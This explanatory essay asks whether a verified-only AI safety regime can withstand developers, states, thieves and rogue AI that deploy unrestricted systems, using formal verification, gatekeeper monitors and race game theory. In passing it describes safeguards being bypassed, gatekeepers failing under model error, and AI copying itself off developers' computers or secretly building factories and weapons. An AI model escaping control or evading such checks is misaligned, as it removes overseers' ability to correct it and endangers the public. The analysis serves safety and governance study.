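# Can a verified-only AI regime withstand actors who deploy unrestricted AI?

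## What is a verified-only AI regime, and who would be outside it?

A verified-only AI regime is a rule that developers may deploy AI above some level of capability or risk only with a mathematical guarantee of safety that others can check by machine. All developers might follow the rule, or only some. So far it is a proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the main technical statement of the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that above a certain threshold developers should have to show that a system is safe, and that testing alone cannot show this. One of their examples is ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

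A guarantee covers only the AI system that has it, not comparable AI that a competitor, a foreign military or a criminal runs without one. It is therefore unclear how much safer people would be for following a verified-only rule. On one view, they are safe only under near-universal compliance, meaning that no actor able to cause a catastrophe runs AI without the guarantee. On another view, they could use verified AI for hardening, which means changing software, infrastructure and institutions so that attacks fail or do less damage, until society can tolerate a few actors who ignore the rule.

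### Proving that a program is safe

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking each step, that a system meets a written specification in every case the model of the system covers. For example, an electronic lock might run a program that stores a twenty-digit key, compares it with whatever someone types, and opens the lock if it finds no mismatch. The specification would be that, for every possible input *x*, if the lock opens on *x*, then *x* is the key.

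Suppose the programmer wrote the comparison so that it runs along the typed digits and stops when they run out. A tester can type a million wrong twenty-digit codes, and the lock will stay shut every time. But if someone presses "enter" without typing anything, the program finds no mismatch and opens the lock. Trying to prove the specification would quickly expose this bug, because the proof has to cover every input, including the empty one. The programmer can fix it by comparing lengths first. The program then reaches the line that opens the lock only if the typed code is as long as the key and matches it at every position, which means the two are identical. This proves that the specification holds for every code, including those nobody has tried.

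Proofs about real software are much longer, and until recently people had to write them by hand. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) gives the standard example of seL4, the verified core of an operating system. It had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. If verification always took that much work, a verified-only rule would be close to a ban. AI can now do some of this work. De Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes an experiment with Lean, the programming language and proof checker that de Moura created. A general-purpose AI, Claude, rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance. It then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) records that in September 2026 OpenAI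 announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics and wrote its results out fully in Lean.

Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because the proof comes as a file, called a proof certificate, that a small program checks line by line. Dalrymple and colleagues compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise, and say a checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code. People who distrust one checker can use another. Lean (2026) lists independent checkers in several programming languages, and anyone may build their own.

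### World model, specification and verifier

The lock's specification covers only its inputs and outputs. The harm an AI might do comes from the later effects of its outputs, for example on a power line or a patient. Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals that address this with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* sets out which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* establishes that the AI, or a given output, meets the specification according to the world model, and supplies a certificate or comparable assurance. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), uses the term "gatekeeper" for the mechanism that lets an output take effect only if it has passed verification.

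In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built a small gatekeeper for running a power grid, one of the uses proposed in that document. The test grid has 14 junctions, five generators and 20 lines. The world model is a set of equations that predict the flow on each line after a command. The specification requires that the grid stay in one piece, no line carry more than its rating, generators stay within their range, and cuts to customers' supply stay within a set limit.

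Suppose a tampered work order leads the AI to propose disconnecting a heavily loaded line. The command is well formed, so it would pass a format check. The gatekeeper takes the present state *x* and the proposed action *a*, computes the predicted next state *f*(*x*, *a*), and releases the command only if that state lies in the safe set *S*. In the predicted state, power has shifted onto neighbouring lines and overloaded one of them, so the gatekeeper blocks the command and passes the case to a human operator with a list of the broken limits. On a grid this small, the gatekeeper can do this check by itself in under a millisecond, but for harder problems the AI would have to supply a certificate.

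Rafy ran 500 trials under simulated attack, using a random generator in place of the AI. The gatekeeper released none of the 421 unsafe commands the generator proposed. Rafy points out that this result is weaker than it sounds, because the same equations were used to classify commands as unsafe and to choose which ones the gatekeeper released. The trials that gave the gatekeeper a wrong model were more informative. About 10% of the unsafe commands got through when the lines could carry 5% less than the model assumed, and about 30% got through when they could carry 20% less.

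So the guarantee holds only as far as the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for model errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in ten thousand, that lower bound is about 90% after a thousand steps and 37% after ten thousand. Designers can raise it by making the model cautious, for instance by assuming lower line ratings than the manufacturer states, but the system will then refuse some commands that would have been safe. They can also have a monitor compare the model's predictions with incoming data and switch to a simple backup controller when the two diverge.

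The guarantee does not have to be absolute either. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, distinguishes proof of an absolute claim ("these two subsystems never run at the same time") from a proved bound ("the chance that this part overheats is at most 1%"). A weaker kind of guarantee is an estimate that provably approaches the right answer as the computer runs for longer. Dalrymple's sample specification is a bound. It requires the AI to have less than a one in ten thousand chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing.

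### Verifying the model or verifying its outputs

Whoever drafts the rule has to decide what the proof should be about. One option is the AI model itself, the trained neural network. The verifier would show before deployment that the network will stay within the specification under all the conditions the world model allows, and after deployment the network would act on its own. This is the more ambitious option, and nobody knows how far it can be taken. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of the ARIA programme's thesis, Ammann concedes that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible. Ammann proposes instead training a second mathematical object alongside the network, one whose existence implies stability and which is far easier to check than to find.

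The other version proves nothing about the network itself and instead checks each action it proposes, as Rafy's gatekeeper does. It then doesn't matter who built the AI or whether anyone understands how it works. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that if a trusted verifier must accept every action before it takes effect, and a safe fallback always exists, then every action taken is within the rules, whatever proposed it. The fallback can be the hard part, since a grid or an aircraft cannot just stop. Dalrymple describes a design in which the verifier checks, before each action, whether a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If it could not, or if the check does not finish in time, the backup takes over. Since the backup can still reach safety after every permitted action, the whole run is safe by induction.

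Checking outputs can block useful work. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no automatic gate on arbitrary programs can block every dangerous one and also pass every safe one, where "dangerous" refers to what a program computes. The title overstates the result. A gate can still block every dangerous program if it also rejects some safe ones, and the proof doesn't cover a grid controller limited to a short menu of commands, because that is not an arbitrary program. But an AI that writes free-form code would have some of its good work rejected, and how much that handicaps its owner against a rival with no gate depends on the balance between defenders and attackers.

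The two versions also differ in how dangerous theft would be. A developer who verifies only outputs keeps a powerful unverified model behind a gate that checks them, and the safety comes from the gate. A thief who copies the model without the gate has an AI with no guarantee. The theft of a verified network is less dangerous, but retraining it produces a different network, which the original proof does not cover.

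### Who is outside

Rafy's proof that the gatekeeper works assumes that every command to the grid passes through it. This assumption is reasonable for the operator's own AI, but it fails if somebody else's AI reaches the switches by another route. A verified-only regime has the same gap on a larger scale.

Call AI of comparable capability *unrestricted* if someone deploys it without the guarantee, whatever other safeguards it has, and call anyone who deploys it while others keep the rule a *defector*. The word implies no broken promise, since many defectors would never have agreed to anything. The category is also wider than it first sounds. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* grants that the method is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. A company that sells a carefully filtered chatbot above the threshold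 would therefore be a defector, along with these others:

| Defector | Aim | Means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival company | Customers and revenue | Its own frontier models and data centres; a legal address that regulators can reach |
| Rival state | Military, economic or intelligence advantage | A national budget, its own laws, and secrecy |
| User of a freely downloadable model | Anything from a hobby to fraud or mass harm | A model that others paid to train, with safeguards the user can strip out |
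| Thief of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | Profit, or a sponsor's goals | A frontier model without its gate, if the thief has the hardware to run it |
| AI outside anyone's control | Whatever goals its training produced | Any computers, money and accounts it can get hold of; copies of itself |

Few of the rule's proponents now expect this list to be empty. In a 2024 document, Dalrymple hoped for a worldwide consensus on gatekeepers. By May 2026 Ammann judged a timely consensus "less likely" and had turned the programme towards making society more resilient. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the plan had relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both peaceful and harmful uses might not become openly available, and that the pace of progress had falsified it. This matters most for the third row of the table, because a regulator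 that can fine a company still has no way to recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. Theft was a concern from the start, and Dalrymple wanted the programme's machine-learning work done in a secure environment, arguing that success would make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents.

The last row is the most speculative. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* raises the concern that sufficiently capable systems could copy themselves out of their developer's computers and spread like malware. An AI that did so would have no owner to threaten or bargain with.

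Some of these actors intend harm and others would cause it by accident, and the difference affects what can stop them. A criminal or a hostile state looks for the weakest point and keeps looking after each failure. Threats of punishment may deter a state, but they are less likely to deter a criminal nobody can identify. A rival company does not want a catastrophe, but its system could do harm nobody asked for because of the gap Dalrymple and colleagues describe between what developers specify and what they intend. Threats do little to prevent an error the company does not know it has made, though liability might persuade it to look harder. An accident can also create an adversary, if a well-meaning company loses control of an AI that then pursues its own goals.

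Let *p* be the proved limit on the chance that verified systems cause a catastrophe, and *q* the chance that somebody outside the regime causes one. The overall chance is then at least *q* and at most *p* + *q*. If *p* is one in ten thousand and *q* is one in twenty, the total lies between 5% and 5.01%, so a better proof can lower the upper limit by at most 0.01 percentage points. Because the proof covers only verified systems, limiting *q* would require something else.

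## Why would a developer deploy unrestricted AI when others hold back?

Some defectors want to do harm, and a few might not care whether a catastrophe happens. Most of the companies and states that can build frontier AI would suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else, but they might still deploy AI without a safety guarantee because they would keep the gains and share the risk with the rest of the world. How tempting this is depends on the size of the gain and the loss, and on what each developer expects its rivals to do.

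### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10, such as a market or a military advantage. Each can comply with the verified-only rule or defect by deploying unrestricted AI. If both make the same choice, each gets 5. If only one defects, it gets all 10. Each unrestricted deployment also has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. If at least one disaster occurs, each developer loses *L*, whoever caused it. With one deployment, each developer's expected loss is 0.1*L*. With two, it is 0.19*L*, because the chance that neither causes a disaster is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

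| | B complies | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A complies** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −0.1*L*, B gets 10 − 0.1*L* |
| **A defects** | A gets 10 − 0.1*L*, B gets −0.1*L* | A and B each get 5 − 0.19*L* |

If A expects B to comply, A gets 5 by complying and 10 − 0.1*L* by defecting, so A does better by defecting as long as *L* is below 50. If A expects B to defect, A gets −0.1*L* by complying and 5 − 0.19*L* by defecting, so A does better by defecting as long as *L* is below about 55.6. The same is true for B.

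So when *L* is below 50, each developer defects whatever the other does. At *L* = 40, the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets −2.6, although each would get 5 if both complied. Neither can do better by complying alone, since a lone complier gets −4.

When *L* is between 50 and 55.6, the developers are in an assurance game, in which each is willing to comply but only if it is fairly sure the other will. At *L* = 52, a developer whose rival complies gets 5 by complying and 4.8 by defecting. If the rival defects, it gets −5.2 by complying and −4.88 by defecting. Above 55.6, both comply regardless, because the added risk outweighs the prize even when the rival has already defected.

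*L* is the developer's own loss. The loss to everyone else may be far greater, but it affects the decision only if the developer cares about it or has to pay for it. A company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so a disaster that kills a million people may cost them about as much as one that only bankrupts the company. For compliance to be worthwhile even when a rival complies, *L* has to be 50, ten times the 5 that a developer gets by sharing the prize.

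The assurance range looks narrow here because the calculation treats the two risks as independent. Developers who train similar models by similar methods might well fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, where a second deployment adds no risk, a developer that expects its rival to defect gains 5 by defecting too, however large *L* is, and the assurance game covers every *L* above 50. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. In its model, the catastrophe hits every competitor whoever causes it, so its size cancels out when each side decides whether to move first, and the fear of coming second determines the decision.

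### What verification costs

The payoffs so far leave out the burden of verification. If verification lowers each complier's payoff by 1, a developer whose rival complies gets 4 by complying and 10 − 0.1*L* by defecting, so the lower threshold rises from 50 to 60. A developer whose rival defects gets −1 − 0.1*L* by complying and 5 − 0.19*L* by defecting, so the upper threshold rises from 55.6 to about 66.7. Two developers who each lose 55 in a disaster would have complied before if each was sure the other would, but now each defects whatever the other does.

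In general, if each deployment has a chance *p* of disaster and verification costs *c*, the thresholds are (5 + *c*)/*p* and (5 + *c*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)). At a *p* of 10%, every extra unit of cost raises the lower threshold by 10. The cost, often called the safety tax, can be money, time or performance. How much performance developers would lose by using only verified AI is disputed and depends heavily on the task.

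Nobody has a good estimate of the overhead that a full guarantee would add to a frontier system, though there is an estimate for a much weaker safeguard. When OpenAI began to monitor its most capable models more closely in August 2026, this increased the computing needed for the monitored work by an estimated 20%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

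Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the tax could fall over time. A developer that relies on thorough testing must pay for it again with every new system, which tempts it to cut back on testing. A world model and specification for a power grid describe the grid, so the developer can reuse them for the next AI that runs it. Suppose they cost 5 to build and each system then costs 0.25 to verify. If the developer verifies one system, the cost is 5.25 and the lower threshold is 102.5. If it verifies twenty, the average cost per system is 0.5 and the lower threshold is 55.

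This is a good argument for developers that have already built the models. Somebody still has to pay the initial 5, and a developer that expects to copy a rival's models for free has a reason to wait. A government could pay instead, as the UK does in part through ARIA. The saving also applies only within the domain the model covers, so a developer that moves from power grids to drug design has to build a new model. Even if verification became free, the lower threshold would only fall back to 50, because a lone defector would still get the whole prize.

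### What a certificate can change

In the assurance range, the problem is that neither developer knows what the other will do. When *L* = 52 and verification is free, complying gains a developer 0.2 if its rival complies but loses 0.32 if the rival defects, so it should comply only if it thinks the rival is more than about 62% likely to comply. If both can check each other's proof certificates before they deploy, they no longer have to guess.

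Ammann makes this case in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. If a rival says that its AI passed a set of safety tests, outsiders have to take its word or ask for details of the model that it would rather keep secret. But they can check a proof without trusting anyone. The rival might not even need to show them the system, because a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof can convince a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. One of Ammann's examples is a proof that a computing cluster stayed within an agreed limit on computation during a training run. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries ratified partly because each could verify that the others were not using civilian nuclear work for military purposes.

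Critics have replied that a rival could be running a different machine from the one its certificate describes. Ammann proposes tying the certificate to the system cryptographically and running the system on tamper-resistant hardware, so the parties have to trust the hardware. A rival can also cheat more simply, by presenting a genuine certificate for one system and secretly deploying another. To rule this out, outsiders would need evidence about all of the rival's large computers, including any it has not declared.

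Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how much this kind of secrecy matters. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the better firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The results fall into the same three ranges as in the two-developer game. If the risk is low, racing is a stable outcome and permanent restraint is not. If the risk is high, "pacing", which means staying level with safety research, replaces racing as the stable outcome. In between, both are stable. This middle range can be much wider than the one from 50 to 55.6, since in one of their numerical examples the upper limit is twice the lower one.

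They then suppose that each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, as when a company uses a model internally for months before release. Pacing fails at low risk however short the delay is, and works at high risk however long it is. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is below some limit, because a longer delay lets a firm build up a profitable lead before its rival notices. Even with no delay, firms in this range might still race, since each has good reason to if it expects the other to.

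When *L* is below 50, certificates do not solve the problem. At *L* = 40, a developer that is certain its rival will comply gets 6 by defecting and 5 by complying, so a certificate only assures it that it can take the whole prize by defecting. The payoffs would have to change, and a fine of more than 1 would be enough if the regulator could collect it.

Customers might change the payoffs too. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that buyers of AI usually can't tell how safe a product is, so they can't reward a company for making it safer. A certificate would let them tell. If enough hospitals and banks bought only certified systems, a lone defector might win 8 instead of 10. The lower threshold would then fall from 50 to 30, and two developers facing a loss of 40 would both comply. But buyers mainly care about harm to themselves.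 Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to third parties, who would be most of a catastrophe's victims.

### Races between unequal developers

Real developers also differ in capability and choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both facts in a model of *n* teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

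Suppose that nobody knows how capable any of the *n* teams is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster. It stops lowering its safety when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so the equilibrium safety level is *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller. With *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and 80% for five. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, it is zero.

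The teams become less safe if they learn how capable everyone is. In the last example, if both teams can see both capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from zero to about 42%. A leader that knows its lead is small has to cut safety to stay in front, while one that knows neither capability has less reason to.

This seems to count against certificates, since proof of what a rival's AI can safely do also reveals something about what it can do. It is an argument for zero-knowledge proofs, which could establish that a system is safe without revealing its capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy because their firms can respond to each other. If one speeds up, the other sees it and speeds up too, and the prospect of this restrains both. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot respond. AI companies release new models several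 times a year and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic on this point.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the race has a finish line and that only the winner matters. Askell and colleagues doubt that either has to be true. Companies might keep competing indefinitely, and late entrants can often copy the first mover's research. Developers have less reason to skip verification when being first is worth less.

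Existing models provide little evidence on whether the leader or the laggard is more likely to deploy unsafely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, examines this question for two states. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. At level 3 the technology is completely safe. Both states would rather lose the race than have a disaster.

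In one example, deploying the most powerful version available carries an 11% risk of disaster, and deploying one a level below carries a 1% risk. A laggard at level 1 has only the 11% option, but if it reached level 2, it could deploy equally powerful AI at a 1% risk. Whether it waits depends on how much it hates losing and how likely its current version is to win. It takes the 11% risk only if both are high enough, and otherwise waits until it has caught up. So a hostile laggard that is not too far behind can make a race more dangerous than a tie would be. The leader may also take more risk, hoping to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

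If level 3 stands for AI with a guarantee, the main danger is a hostile state whose unverified AI is already good enough to win with. A state has less reason to gamble if it is far behind or can accept its rival's success. Stafford and colleagues note that outsiders might reduce the danger by helping the trailing state catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the trailing state gives up. They are wary of both options and think reducing the enmity between the states may work better. In their model, greater enmity never lowers the risk and often raises it.

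They also find that making a technology somewhat safer can make a disaster more likely. In an example with fairly low enmity, when the risk from the most powerful version is above about 20%, neither state has to use that version before level 3. When the risk is below about 17%, both use it at every stage. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes things worse overall, though reducing it further helps.

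The same can happen in the two-developer game. At *L* = 55 with free verification, two developers who each expect the other to comply will both comply, and there is no risk from unrestricted AI. If better filters and monitoring reduce the risk of an unrestricted deployment from 10% to 8%, the lower threshold rises to 62.5, so both defect, and the chance of at least one disaster is about 15%. Safeguards that fall short of proof can therefore undermine a verified-only rule by reducing the risk of each violation.

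### More competitors, and one that commits

The temptation to defect alone grows with the number of developers. If five of them share the prize of 10, each gets 2 by complying, so a lone defector that takes the whole prize gains an extra 8. Defecting alone is then worthwhile until *L* reaches 80, compared with 50 for two developers.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar effect in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI would, on average, leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe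 would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

The study also has the more hopeful result that if one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the two-developer game, one side's commitment changes the other's choice only in the assurance range, because each can only comply or defect. In the Chicago model, firms instead choose how much to spend on speed, and a firm presumably has less use for extra speed when its rival is slower.

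This suggests that members of a verified-only regime could influence developers who never join. Publishing certificates would be one way to make the members' commitment convincing. But a rival that slows down and spends more on safety may still deploy unrestricted AI, so it would remain a defector, though a safer one.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Semafor describes it as a pledge to stop training a model that crossed a certain threshold unless the company could be sure of safety. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that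 paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix adds commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The July 2026 version still has that appendix. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any existing safeguards. Anthropic also promised to match competitors' safeguards where these work better and cost about the same.

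A developer in the assurance range would promise to comply if others do, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same promise just as sincerely. At *L* = 40, both developers are better off if both comply, so both have reason to support a common rule, but each would still gain by breaking it. We could tell the two cases apart by seeing whether Anthropic kept to the stricter safeguards once its rivals had adopted them, but the rivals have not done so. The policy also says that the situation that worried Anthropic, in which one developer pauses while others press on, had not yet arisen. The change therefore shows that Anthropic was unwilling to promise to pause alone, but not that it passed up a pause it would otherwise have made.

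Public support for slowing down is ambiguous in the same way. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing frontier AI development in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm might want industry-wide rules whether or not it is public-spirited, because they would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

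Besides competition, Anthropic's announcement (2026) attributes the change to capability thresholds that turned out to be much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, stronger models were available. A verified-only rule would avoid part of this problem, because a certificate either passes the check or doesn't. But the rule applies only above some level of capability or risk, and regulators would have to use much the same tests to decide which models are above it.

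The change may also have made future promises less useful. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety pledges from any AI company worthless. In the Chicago model, a firm's commitment slows its rivals only if they believe it, and they have little reason to believe one that the firm can rewrite when competition gets harder.

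### OpenAI pauses for two weeks

OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 at first seems to support the other side. In August it said it had paused AI training for two weeks, as Fortune (2026) reported, after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. It introduced new monitoring and a rule that staff must pause a training run or evaluation if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

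OpenAI accepted a delay while its main rival was not pausing. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That made a delay awkward for OpenAI, and a developer that always put speed first would not have accepted it.

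Still, two weeks is a short delay when the prize may be worth many years of profit. The danger was also in OpenAI's own model, and the company had good reason to fear being blamed for it. It paused training, whereas a verified-only rule restricts deployment, and it resumed with better monitoring rather than a proof. The episode shows that a company will hold back briefly and alone when it sees a particular danger in its own system. It is much weaker evidence that the company would keep a finished product off the market for a year because nobody could verify it.

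It also does not test the Chicago result that one firm's commitment slows the others, because Anthropic took its position before OpenAI announced the pause, and OpenAI had not committed to staying slower. The Next Web observed in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that neither company was stopping.

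## Is everyone only as safe as the least restricted actor?

If at least one developer is likely to deploy unrestricted AI, the value of a verified-only rule depends on how much harm that developer could do. On the strictest view, a single defector makes everyone who follows the rule unsafe. Dalrymple and colleagues come close to this view when they grant that solving the technical problems of AI safety is "not sufficient if the solutions are not globally implemented". It is unclear from this sentence whether "globally" means everywhere or only widely.

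Policy documents are often just as vague. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues for a worldwide framework on the grounds that no country can escape AI's effects, but one country's rules can do little to constrain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that coalitions usually deal with AI risks better than single companies or countries. But a coalition can leave out much of the world, and whether it is large enough depends on how its members' efforts combine with what everyone else does.

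### How separate efforts combine

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer sorted shared goods by how individual contributions combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies his three cases to computer systems and explains them with city walls. If a wall's strength depends on its builders' total work, a hard worker can make up for an idle one. If the wall's height varies and attackers climb over at the lowest point, the wall is a "weakest-link" good. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, their protection is a "best-shot" good.

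In one example, ten households defend a city, and each values the city's survival at 1. An effort of *x* produces a wall that holds with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ. If each unit of effort takes *c* from a household's payoff, the household stops building when the wall holds with probability 1 − *c*, because further work would then reduce its payoff overall. For nine households *c* is 0.01, and for the tenth, which has poor tools, it is 0.5. With total effort or a best shot, the nine provide a wall that holds 99% of the time. With a weakest link, the tenth household stops at 50%, and the other nine stop there too, since raising their own stretches higher would not make the city safer.

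Varian finds that adding members makes a weakest-link system less reliable, even though it makes a total-effort system more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome. The worry about a verified-only rule is likewise that, even as verification gets better and cheaper for those who want it and the number of developers grows, the group is still no safer than its most reckless member. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it dropped its pledge to pause.

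The nine households would be better off helping the tenth. When everyone's costs and benefits are counted, the best wall in this example holds about 94% of the time, but the tenth household won't build it without a subsidy or a penalty. Varian shows that making people pay for whatever damage results is not enough in the weakest-link case. A court has to set a standard of care and charge only those who fall below it. A proof certificate could serve as that standard, but only for developers a court can reach.

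AI risk does not fit the weakest-link case exactly. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot goods as extremes, with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods between them. In a weaker-link good, the lowest contributions count most, but the others still count. Suppose nine developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a tenth has a 20% chance, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 27%. If the nine verify their systems and reduce their risk to 0.01% each, the total falls to 20%. If instead only the tenth reduces its risk, to 1%, the total falls to just under 10%. So the nine gain something by verifying, but they would gain more by changing the outsider's behaviour.

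### A world that one group could destroy

The case for universal compliance is strongest when a single success is enough to cause disaster. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

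Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, civilisation's devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everybody abhors, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

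Two of Bostrom's imagined technologies show that the danger depends on how much damage each bad actor can do, as well as on how many there are. Both require a team of five semi-skilled people to work for a year. The first produces a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities might escape destruction in that world, which might not quite count as vulnerable. The second produces a biological agent that can kill billions from a single point of release. Only one team has to succeed, and he expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He points out that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

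Unrestricted AI would make the world vulnerable in this sense if it put a project of the deadlier kind within reach of many small groups. It could also make the world vulnerable without fanatics, by giving powerful actors with ordinary motives a reason to risk devastation. Bostrom puts technologies that do this in a separate category, which includes gambles whose possible harm falls on other people. An example would be a company that accepts a 10% chance of disaster to win a market.

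Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), doubts the common argument that if everybody has powerful AI, the well-behaved majority of systems will defeat the dangerous few. The outcome depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources an attacker needs to do harm with those a defender needs to prevent it. This balance varies by kind of attack, and an attacker can choose the kind that most favours offence, prepare in secret, and strike before anyone has a countermeasure. Bengio concludes that safety will in the long run require every country to take part.

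The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* gives an even bleaker version of the argument, in which developers have already learned to make AI do what its owner wants. More and more people would then own AI that can improve itself, and eventually one of them would tell it to hide, build up its own factories and develop new weapons until one worked. Better network security would not stop this, because the AI would work outside the network. The argument depends on nobody noticing the growing factories, which would need land, power and materials. If others could detect them early, the number of owners would matter much less.

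### Defectors who mean well

Someone trying to help could also cause a catastrophe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group whose members all want the common good, and any one of them can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the step's value with some error. If the step is harmful, most will hold back, but the member who most overestimates its value may go ahead. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so, and it took only one person who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

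If each of *N* members has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step worthwhile, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In one worked example, the step is harmful enough that *p* is about 16%. With four members, the chance that somebody takes it is about 50%.

For AI, the harmful step would be deploying a system that its developer wrongly believes is safe. GovAI counts 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, so 12 companies is a reasonable number for an illustration. The table also includes larger groups because states and users of downloadable models may also be able to defect.

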